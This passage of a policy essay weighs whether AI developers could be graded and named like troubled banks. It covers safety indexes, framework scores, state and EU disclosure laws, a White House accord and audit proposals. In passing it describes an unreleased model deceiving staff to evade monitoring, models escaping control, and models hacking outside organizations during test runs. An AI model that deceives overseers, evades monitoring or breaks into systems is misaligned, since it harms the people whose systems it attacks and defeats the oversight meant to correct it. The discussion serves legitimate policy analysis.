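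The committee also supported a special insolvency regime for universities. Times Higher Education's *No case for insolvency regime for universities, government says* (2026) reported that the government said in July it was "not currently persuaded" that one was needed.

### When users can discipline a firm

For users to discipline a firm, they need somewhere else to go, and managers need to be able to fix the fault that drove them away. Their departure should also cost the firm enough to get its attention without ruining it for those who cannot leave. The four lists differ on all of these points:

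| List | Could users go elsewhere? | Could managers fix the fault? | Would departures harm those who stayed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polluting plants | Rarely, as neighbors would have to move | Often, with repairs, new equipment or permits | Hardly |
| Nursing homes | New residents often could, current ones less easily | Often, if the home could pay for better care | Possibly, if lost income led to fewer staff |
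| American colleges | Applicants could, enrolled students less easily | Missed deadlines yes, insolvency much less | Yes, at colleges that depended on enrollment |
| English universities | Applicants could, enrolled students less easily | Only partly, since demand across the sector has fallen | Yes, through cuts or closure |

The clearest evidence of improvement comes from the polluting plants, whose neighbors had the least choice. This suggests that publicity can work without pressure from customers, by embarrassing managers and the officials who are supposed to supervise the plants. Publishing a watchlist could therefore be worthwhile even where most users cannot leave or, like insured depositors, have little reason to.

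A plant could also correct its fault by repairing its equipment, and a state could begin enforcement. A university short of students has a much harder task, because being named may worsen the shortage. The Office for Students reported in December 2026 that international recruitment had fallen by 15.3 percent in a year, and managers at a single university can do little about that.

Publishing a watchlist of nursing homes can protect some people and harm others. Families have good reason to avoid a home with dangerous care, even if this hurts its finances, because its residents are already being harmed. But if empty beds lead the home to cut staff, residents who cannot move may be worse off. Regulators could reduce this risk by giving a home extra inspections or help to improve when they name it. In 2019, CMS gave candidates neither extra inspections nor help.

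The danger to those who stay also depends on what the regulator can offer them. In the American stress test of 2009, the government promised capital before it published the shortfalls, and no run followed. English students have no similar promise. The Office for Students told MPs that it probably could not secure reasonable outcomes for students if a large university with many faculties closed. Lapworth said that the regulator's methods had worked reasonably well for small institutions. These made up 17 of the 24 institutions closest to leaving the market in November 2025. The regulator could therefore start by naming small institutions once it has arranged places elsewhere for their students.

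## What is published and withheld about the safety of AI developers

No government examines the companies that build advanced AI as regularly or as deeply as supervisors examine banks. AI safety ratings, which are grades of how well a developer manages the risk of severe harm from its systems, therefore come from outsiders who work mostly from what the developer has published. Since 2025, American states and the European Union have begun to collect some safety information that the public does not see.

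### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

Twice a year, a panel of experts grades leading AI companies for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on the American school scale, on which an A is worth 4 points and a C is worth 2.

| Company | Grade | Score | Previous grade | Answered the institute's survey |
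|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | No |

The institute's staff first collect evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release and how well it protects whistleblowers. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Existential safety means preparing for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and grade each company in the domains they know best. They decide for themselves how much each indicator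 matters.

If three experts give a company a B (3.0), a C+ (2.3) and a C (2.0) for governance, its governance score is the average, 2.43. The institute then averages the six domain scores, so a company can make up for poor preparation by being open. Anthropic earned a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, and each counts for a sixth of its overall grade. Bank examiners, by contrast, can let one bad component decide a bank's composite rating.

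Most of the evidence comes from what companies publish about themselves, news reports and answers to a 35-question survey. Only four of the 37 indicators are results from safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of how a model behaves. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also cannot assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this.

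The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but answering is also one of the indicators, and a company that doesn't answer gives the panel less information to credit. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the edition in which it stopped answering. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall was due to worse safety and how much to not answering.

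Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, so it has less control over them than a company that keeps its models on its own servers. Mistral has not published a safety framework, though releasing models openly does not prevent it from doing so.

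The index is better at detecting weakened promises, because anyone can compare two versions of a public document. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement in place.

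Other outsiders test the models directly. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a comparison of how leading models behave as autonomous agents. The comparison found large differences, with downloadable models doing worst. Tests like these do not depend on a company's promises, but outsiders can run them only on models they can use. Outsiders learn little from them about unreleased models or how well the company is managed.

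### Scores for published safety frameworks

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and managing catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published.

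They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four subjects, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and deciding who in the company is responsible. A framework gets 0 percent for a criterion it does not mention, 25 percent for one it partly addresses, and 100 percent for one on which it meets the highest possible standard. A firm commitment earns more than a phrase such as "we may consider." Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others checked the scores.

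Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI at 33 percent. Cohere, a Canadian company, scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of its peers on every criterion. This invented example with two equally important criteria shows the method:

| | Commits to outside audits | Describes how a catastrophe could unfold | Average |
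|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 75% | 10% | 42.5% |
| Company B | 25% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Best practice on each | 75% | 50% | 62.5% |

A company that combined the best promises in the twelve real frameworks would score 54 percent, triple the typical company's score but still well short of the standard. Every framework scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk the company would accept, and seven scored zero for internal audits.

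These scores are based entirely on published promises. Rating a developer this way is like rating a bank from its lending manual without examining its loans. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a careful company with a sparse framework may score too low, and that a company may score too high if it doesn't keep its promises. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although its framework had promised to share such results.

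The scores also age quickly. The researchers scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.

The two ratings disagree about some companies. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, 21 percent to 20, while the Future of Life Institute gives Google DeepMind the clearly better grade. Stelling and colleagues explain that they counted only explicit commitments in the frameworks, whereas other raters also credit safety research and other documents. Agreement between the two ratings is weaker evidence than it seems, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence to assess frameworks, although its own panel sets the grades. SaferAI also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

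### What American states collect and publish

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires AI developers to publish some safety information and to send other information to the state confidentially. The strictest rules apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025).

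These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change it, they have 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It covers incidents in which a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Developers can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but generally have to explain why.

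Much less is public about models that a company uses only internally. Developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from these models, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them.

Suppose a developer discovers on March 1, 2027, that an unreleased model has deceived its staff to get around their monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The developer has until March 16 to tell the office. State officials may pass the report to the governor, the legislature or other agencies, but a newspaper could not obtain it under California's public records law, which, according to the legal database Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use and reports from employees. The public might first learn of the incident in 2028,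 from an annual report that combines information about incidents and, like the FDIC's count of problem banks, leaves out the names.

The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's state-chartered banks. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the office answers to the head of the department. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act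 for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the office can write its own rules.

The New York office must publish a list of the large developers that have filed the required disclosure statements, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. A developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day. The list is almost the opposite of a problem list because it will name the companies that have complied, and it won't show whether their models are safe.

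Illinois has gone further by requiring outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The center adds that New York's legislature passed a similar requirement but removed it after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

From January 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework requirements or materially departed from them. These audits will test whether companies do what they promise, which neither outside rating can do. But a company with a vague framework may pass easily. For example, if it has promised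 only that it "may consider" a pause, an auditor could hardly find a breach.

California is instead regulating the auditors. Two laws signed in September 2026 create a state registry of AI auditors and a voluntary credential for those that meet higher standards, but do not require developers to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A developer that hires one may be better protected if someone sues it over harm from its model. Governor Gavin Newsom also asked for advice by November 16 on placing auditors inside AI companies.

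### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk," which broadly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A company can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office, as Stelling and colleagues explain, but they need to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. European officials may therefore see much more than the public does.

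Article 52 of the Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. A model qualifies because it is very capable or widely used, so the list would include even the most careful developer's best model. The Commission can also evaluate models itself in some circumstances, but the Act does not require it to publish safety grades for developers.

### Federal reviews and the White House accord

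The US government examines some AI models before their release. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets federal agencies spend up to a month before release checking the most advanced systems for national security risks, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Developers can choose whether to take part.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows how little outsiders may learn from such a review. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited the model to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess its capabilities, and released it to the public on July 9. The public could see that OpenAI had delayed the release, but the government had not published the framework for its reviews. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on September 9, policy advocates asked Trump to publish the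 framework.

On September 29, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the four kinds of oversight the companies promised:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, including for dangerous abilities and attempts to hack other systems
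- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the internal and external reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies have since agreed to deadlines, the White House said on December 3, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By December 31, 2026, they will form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then.

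The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, although the companies will meet to develop standards. Two auditors could therefore examine similar companies in different ways. The auditors' reports go to each company's board, and the accord does not commit the companies to publishing them.

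### Whether anyone keeps an AI problem list

No regulator is known to keep a problem list of AI developers, either public or secret. These are the arrangements that come closest:

| Arrangement | What the public sees | What goes to officials or the board | Grade or list |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frameworks, summaries of risk assessments, yearly totals without names | Incident reports and assessments of internal use | Neither |
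| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Frameworks and transparency reports | Incident reports | List of developers that have filed disclosures |
| Illinois's SB 315, audits from 2028 | Framework, audit summary and redacted report | The developer keeps the full audit report | Finding on compliance, but no grade |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Some summaries | Frameworks | List of models with systemic risk |
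| White House accord | No required reports | Internal and external audit reports | Neither |

None of these arrangements requires officials to examine every major developer regularly and grade them all on one scale, which is how American supervisors produce the list of problem banks. An agency could still privately judge which developers worry it most. The three failing grades from the Future of Life Institute look more like a problem list, but the institute has no right to enter a company and cannot order it to change.

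### Proposals to examine developers from inside

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organization GovAI, Peter Wills proposes that governments supervise AI developers much as they supervise banks. The law would forbid companies from doing certain things, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to a supervisor. Officials could then read internal documents, interview employees at any level and observe meetings. They could also find out about powerful models that a company was using but had not announced.

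The supervisor could choose how to respond. At first it might only spread good safety practices from one company to another. If it found serious risks, it could delay a release, order changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a company's license. Wills argues that this flexibility suits a technology whose worst dangers are still uncertain, because the government can build expertise without writing rigid rules too early.

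Wills acknowledges that officials might defer too much to companies that can offer them much higher salaries, or might use their discretion arbitrarily, and that hackers might target a supervisor that held many companies' secrets. The post proposes no public grades or examination reports. Its plan relies partly on cooperation, since companies that share information freely could expect lighter oversight. Publishing what the supervisor learned might weaken the incentive to share, as Prescott argued about banks.

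*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving most of the work to private auditors instead. They would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. They would need access to staff, the inner workings of models, and records of training and computing use. Some of its authors work for organizations that test AI systems or deal in AI insurance, which could gain business if companies adopted the plan.

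The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they see more confidential information and look at the company more broadly. The paper recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

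These levels measure how much confidence to place in an audit, not how safe the company is. A developer could pass a level 1 audit because the auditor saw too little to find a serious fault, while a level 2 audit of a safer developer might find several. If the levels were published without the findings, readers could easily mistake them for safety grades.

Brundage and colleagues also address two weaknesses of existing audits and ratings. To stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, they propose standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and a public-interest body to oversee the auditors. Because an AI system can change within days, they want each finding to expire automatically when the assumptions behind it no longer hold.

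Auditors would write up their conclusions, reasoning and recommendations in a standard format. Boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full reports, while the public could get a summary or a redacted version. The authors think that full publication would expose information that should stay confidential, and that outsiders would need expert help to interpret the reports. What the public learned would therefore depend on how much the auditor and the company chose to disclose.

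## Which of the banking arguments apply to AI developers

Writers on AI policy have borrowed from financial regulation. Wills suggests that governments supervise developers much as they supervise banks. Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes a body like the one through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government oversight. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) draws on finance, health care and aviation for ways to report safety information.

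These writers focus mainly on who should oversee developers and who should receive their information. There is almost no direct evidence on whether the arguments about naming troubled banks also apply to published AI grades. The judgments in the last column are inferences from the banking evidence, not findings by these writers.

| Argument about naming banks | What has to be true | Whether it holds for AI developers |
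|---|---|---|
| Naming a weak firm can start a run | Creditors can demand cash at once, and the last to ask may lose money | Mostly not, though a developer that needs new funding could lose it |
| Outsiders will discipline weak firms | The people who react would suffer if the firm failed | For some harms only |
| Grades tell outsiders something useful | Past failures confirm that low grades mean danger | Not yet known |
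| Publicity makes firms less candid | Examiners depend on what firms tell them | Yes, probably more than in banking |
| Secrecy lets officials delay | Officials find it costly to act | Yes, if any official has the power to act |

### Who could abandon a developer

In a bank run, depositors hurry because the bank repays them in the order they ask. An AI developer's customers mostly pay for a service, so the company owes them little money, and those who cancel last are no worse off than those who cancel first. Shareholders who sell are paid by whoever buys their shares, so their sales don't reduce the company's cash.

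A developer still depends on several groups that could leave, at very different speeds:

| Group | How soon it could leave | What the developer would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Days to months, depending on contracts and the work of switching | Revenue |
| Shareholders | Seconds, if the shares trade publicly | No cash, but new shares would raise less |
| Lenders | At once for new loans, usually later for existing ones | Credit |
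| Insurers | Usually when the policy ends | Cover against lawsuits and other losses |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | When their contracts end or allow it | The computers that run its models |
| Staff | Weeks | Skills and inside knowledge |

A rich developer could survive most of these departures for a long time. Anthropic had about $230 billion in cash after selling shares in November 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). WSB Radio's *Anthropic surges in market debut after biggest IPO on record* reports that it had $6.2 billion in debt and $70 billion in computing commitments for the next 12 months. It could have repaid all its debt and still paid for that year's computing three times over. But its longer-term commitments total $900 billion, nearly four times its cash, so it would eventually need revenue or new funding.

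A smaller developer would have less time. Suppose it has $10 billion in cash, takes in $20 billion a year and spends $30 billion, so it needs $10 billion from investors every year. If a low grade scares investors off, the developer runs out of money in a year. If half its customers leave as well, it runs out in six months unless it cuts its spending.

A developer trying to raise $10 billion could face something like a run, because each investor has to guess what the others will do. An investor who puts in $2 billion may lose it if nobody provides the other $8 billion. Short-term lenders face the same problem in Bouvard and colleagues' model. But the developer would have months to find other backers, while Silicon Valley Bank had about two days.

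Cloud suppliers could stop a developer fastest, since its models cannot run without computers. But they have contracts to honor, and some have also invested in developers. The Irish Times reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Google were among the suppliers that led a $26 billion private purchase of Anthropic's shares. Publishing a low grade therefore seems much less likely to destroy a developer than to destroy a weak bank with large uninsured deposits.

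### Whether a developer's failure would make the public safer

No agency manages the failure of an AI developer as the FDIC does for a bank. If a low grade ruined a developer, the public could end up better or worse off than if the developer had stayed in business.

The failed company would at least stop training new models, and its competitors might take more care to avoid failing too. How much this reduced the danger would depend on who took its place. In Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If customers and researchers moved to a rival three months behind, the leader's failure might delay the most advanced AI by about three months. If the rival was also less careful, the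 public could face more risk.

The failed company's models would still exist too. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are stored in files that creditors could sell and thieves could copy. Protecting them takes constant work, which a bankrupt company might not have the staff to do. Mathur reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

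The danger may be greatest just before a company fails. A developer running out of money could be tempted to gamble, as the owners of insolvent savings institutions were in the 1980s. Suppose it can release a model without finishing its safety tests. There is a 90 percent chance that the release earns $5 billion and a 10 percent chance that it causes $50 billion of damage to other people. On average, the release does half a billion dollars more harm than good:

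0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 50 = −0.5

A company worth $100 billion that had to pay for the damage would finish the tests first. A company with only $2 billion left cannot lose more than that, so for its owners the gamble is worth $4.3 billion on average:

0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 2 = 4.3

A low grade that weakened a developer's finances without stopping it from operating could therefore make it more dangerous. An AI supervisor would need a plan for such developers before it published grades, just as the government had a plan for weak banks before it published the 2009 stress test results. The plan might give the supervisor the power to delay a failing developer's releases and secure its models.

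It is not always a success when an AI developer keeps its funding, because its AI models may be unsafe. Some economic models of banking assume that a bank keeping its funding is a success.

### Whether buyers and investors would care about a grade

Uninsured depositors lose money if their bank fails, but an AI developer's customers would be harmed by only some of its safety failures. A customer would suffer if the developer's agent deleted their files, for example, but would lose nothing if a criminal used the same model to attack a hospital.

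Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Customers would mostly react to poor marks for unintended behavior and data security. A single grade would not show which risks a company managed badly, so customers could not easily respond even to the risks that affected them.

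Buyers may also prefer a more capable model to a safer one. A business might have to choose between a developer with a B for safety, whose model completes 80 of the business's 100 test tasks, and one with a D, whose model completes 90. If it chose the second, the business would get the full benefit of the ten extra tasks, while the public would share any increase in the risk of catastrophe. According to Lawfare, a company that invests more in safety releases its models later, loses customers, and may then lose the investors it needs to pay for computing power. If so, a good grade might even put off investors who took it as a sign of slow releases.

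Customers have even less influence over developers that give their models away. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* notes that users can download and adapt models from DeepSeek and Mistral, both of which received failing grades from the Future of Life Institute in July 2026. Someone who runs a downloaded model on computers other than the developer's need not pay the developer, so the developer may lose no revenue if that person stops using it.

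Lawsuits and insurance could make developers pay for harm to the public. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that AI companies face new lawsuits over loss of control of their systems. If courts award large damages, investors will have more reason to read safety grades. Insurers will too, but only if their policies cover the harm. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments resolve insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and that government contracts require developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers those risks.

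Insurers would not need a public grade, because an AI auditor could share its findings with them in confidence, much as regulators use secret ratings to help set banks' deposit insurance premiums. The best argument for publishing the findings comes from the polluting plants on the Environmental Protection Agency's list. Publicity reduced violations at those plants even though most neighbors could not go elsewhere.

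### Anthropic's stock market debut

Events in November 2026 show how hard it is to tell whether investors care about safety. On November 18, a group led by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers said that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company." They accused it of racing to build self-improving AI, while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. One signer, the physicist Max Tegmark, urged investors to think twice about buying the shares, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

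The shares began trading the next day and closed 17 percent above the $83 offer price. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were available. The Nasdaq composite index fell 2.3 percent that day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

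Investors did not abandon the company, but this was a poor test of whether a safety rating would affect them. Anthropic sold the shares to its first investors on the evening of November 18, hours after the statement came out. If the statement reduced demand, the offer price may already have reflected that. The 17 percent gain shows only that buyers on the stock market would pay more than the offer price. A researcher also could not calculate an abnormal return, because the shares had no trading history.

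The statement also contained little that was new to investors. Anthropic had already warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*. The signers had no power to inspect the company, and a few of them had founded or led other AI firms, so investors could have suspected a commercial motive. A supervisor that had read the company's internal records might have been more persuasive.

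The choice of date also matters. On November 24 the shares closed at $81.91, below the offer price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*. Analysts blamed a general fall in AI shares and the large number of new shares on the market. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that the price had reached $122.18 by December 3. Someone who looked only at the first day could reach the opposite conclusion about the statement from someone who looked only at November 24, and neither conclusion would be justified.

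Another episode that month seems to contradict the idea that investors punish caution. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. Investors may have been reassured or thought that six weeks would make little difference. They had also heard unconfirmed rumors over the weekend that Anthropic had found new ways to defeat encryption, and the shares were in the middle of a six-session rally.

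Researchers would need several publicly traded developers with months of share prices, and grades that changed on known dates, to measure the effect of a grade. That will not be possible for some time. Anthropic was the first company devoted entirely to AI to go public, and OpenAI has postponed its offering until 2027. Google and Meta have traded for years, but a change in an AI safety grade might hardly move their share prices because they earn so much from advertising.

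### Staff who leave

Researchers may be better placed than customers to discipline a developer. They are hard to replace, they can see things that outsiders cannot, and many care about harm to the public. A published grade could influence where they work.

Staff have already used resignations to put pressure on developers. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon announced on September 9 that he had left Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to the risk surged, and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned soon afterward. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson complained that developers were not nearly careful enough and blamed their culture.

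On October 8 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, called on others to follow. His open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) was addressed to researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. After Anthropic's share sale made many of its employees rich, he said in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that AI researchers who care about humanity and democracy should reconsider what they are doing.

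Departures could also make a developer less safe, because the people most likely to leave over a bad safety grade are those who care most about safety. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom work on safety. After a low grade, 30 of the safety researchers leave, along with 20 of the others. The company loses only 5 percent of its researchers but 30 percent of those working on safety. It might then release its next model with little delay but with fewer people to test it.

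The result would be different if the people who build the most capable models left, or if managers moved them to safety work to persuade others to stay. Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety, security and related work in recent months and was moving over 100 others. The resignations and criticism may have contributed to these moves, although Amodei described them as proactive.

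Employees' shares could weaken or strengthen this kind of pressure. Employees may lose a great deal if they leave before their shares vest, which is when they fully own them. Those who can sell their shares may feel freer to leave.

### Whether a grade would predict harm

Researchers could check bank ratings against hundreds of failures, but they have no comparable record for AI developers. The Future of Life Institute grades only nine companies, and none has yet caused the kind of catastrophe the grades are partly meant to help prevent.

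A few years without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the size of the risk. Suppose each of nine developers had a 5 percent chance of causing one each year. The chance that none of them would do so in three years is 0.95 to the 27th power, or about 25 percent. A clean three-year record would be fairly unsurprising even if the danger were large, and it would not be enough to tell whether a company graded C was safer than one graded F.

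Smaller incidents are more common, but they are hard to compare with grades. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases from 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organizations' systems. In July, those four developers had the four highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index. If low grades predicted incidents, more of the other five companies would probably be on the list.

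However, the list includes only incidents that somebody found and made public. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and discovered that its model had hacked three organizations. A developer that did not review its test runs might never discover such an incident. The companies with the best grades may also run more tests and have more capable models, which would give them more chances to record a problem.

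Kolt and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covers tangible harms from AI systems in use, but not near misses. They want developers to report near misses to governments, other developers and independent experts. Supervisors could then check whether developers with low grades had more near misses, provided that all developers looked equally hard for them. Even then, nobody would know how closely near misses predict a catastrophe.

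AI grades might also go out of date in weeks rather than months, although Brundage and colleagues note that a company's governance and safety culture change more slowly than its models. For now, an AI grade can show how well a developer follows good practices at a particular time, but it cannot support the claim that a catastrophe is "highly probable," as a rating of 5 does for a bank's failure.

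### Candor, delay and attackers

Prescott's argument that publicity makes banks hide their losses seems to apply strongly to AI. Bank examiners can check loan files against payments and property values, but an AI examiner would depend more on the developer's own tests, and the developer could avoid finding a problem by not testing for it. Developers already sometimes wait to reveal bad news, even when no official grade depends on it. KTVU reports that Google disclosed in September 2026, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, that its model had hacked into three companies in May.

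Brundage and colleagues write that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. If a bad result led to a bad public grade, developers would have more reason to use that influence. A supervisor with a legal right to enter would be harder for developers to influence, but would still need employees to speak freely.

Kolt and colleagues suggest rewarding candor instead, by letting developers receive information about risks from others only if they contribute such information themselves. Developers would give details of how they build their models only to governments. The reward might be worth less to the leading developer, because it has more to share than other developers and perhaps less to learn from them.

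Publicity might also help expose official delay, like the delay that kept insolvent savings institutions open in the 1980s. An official who could block an AI model might hesitate because blocking it would hurt a major company or let foreign rivals catch up. If the public knew that the developer had a failing grade, the official would have to explain the delay. But this requires an official with the power to intervene, which Amodei has proposed, and a government willing to publish. In June 2026, the US government told its AI testing center to stop publishing evaluations, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #172*.

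Disclosing that a developer protects its model weights poorly could help hackers find a model worth stealing. This problem hardly arises with a bank's capital or loans, because knowing that a bank has made bad loans does not help a depositor rob it. Even a bare grade, with no details of the developer's weaknesses, could help hackers choose a target.

Publishing an incident is less risky after the developer has fixed the weakness, because publishing an unfixed weakness mainly helps attackers. Other companies can learn from an account of a past breach, and customers can be warned. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports on an October open letter whose signers wanted AI breaches made public.

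### Four ways to publish

Suppose a supervisor had examined nine developers and graded each from 1 to 5. It could publish totals, old grades, the names of the worst developers or every grade.

#### Totals only

Regulators could show legislators whether the industry was getting safer by publishing only the number of developers with each grade, without revealing to hackers which developers had poor grades. If the number rated 4 or 5 rose from two to five in a year, legislators would have good reason to act.

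But publishing only the total number of listed firms does much less to hide which firms they are when the industry is small. Only about 1 percent of American banks are on the FDIC's problem list. If two of nine developers were on an AI list, that would be 22 percent. People would guess which two, and might guess wrong. Publishing a count of incidents and near misses instead would avoid some of this guessing, especially if the supervisor also reported how much testing had produced them.

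#### Delayed grades

Publishing grades after a delay would give developers time to fix security weaknesses before they became public. It would also let researchers check whether the supervisor had been too lenient and whether low grades preceded serious incidents. These checks are more valuable for AI than for banking because nobody yet knows how well grades for AI developers work.

The main objection to delaying publication is that buyers and staff would learn about models the company might already have replaced. A grade released a year late could mislead them about current risks, and a developer could release a dangerous model and withdraw it before its grade appeared. Delayed publication works better for findings about governance and past security than for findings about a particular model.

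#### A list of the worst

A short list would direct attention to the companies that most need to change. The supervisor could base it on faults that are easy to verify, such as refusing inspectors access or failing to repair a serious weakness by a deadline. The list would then depend less on uncertain estimates of catastrophic risk, and a company would know exactly how to get off it.

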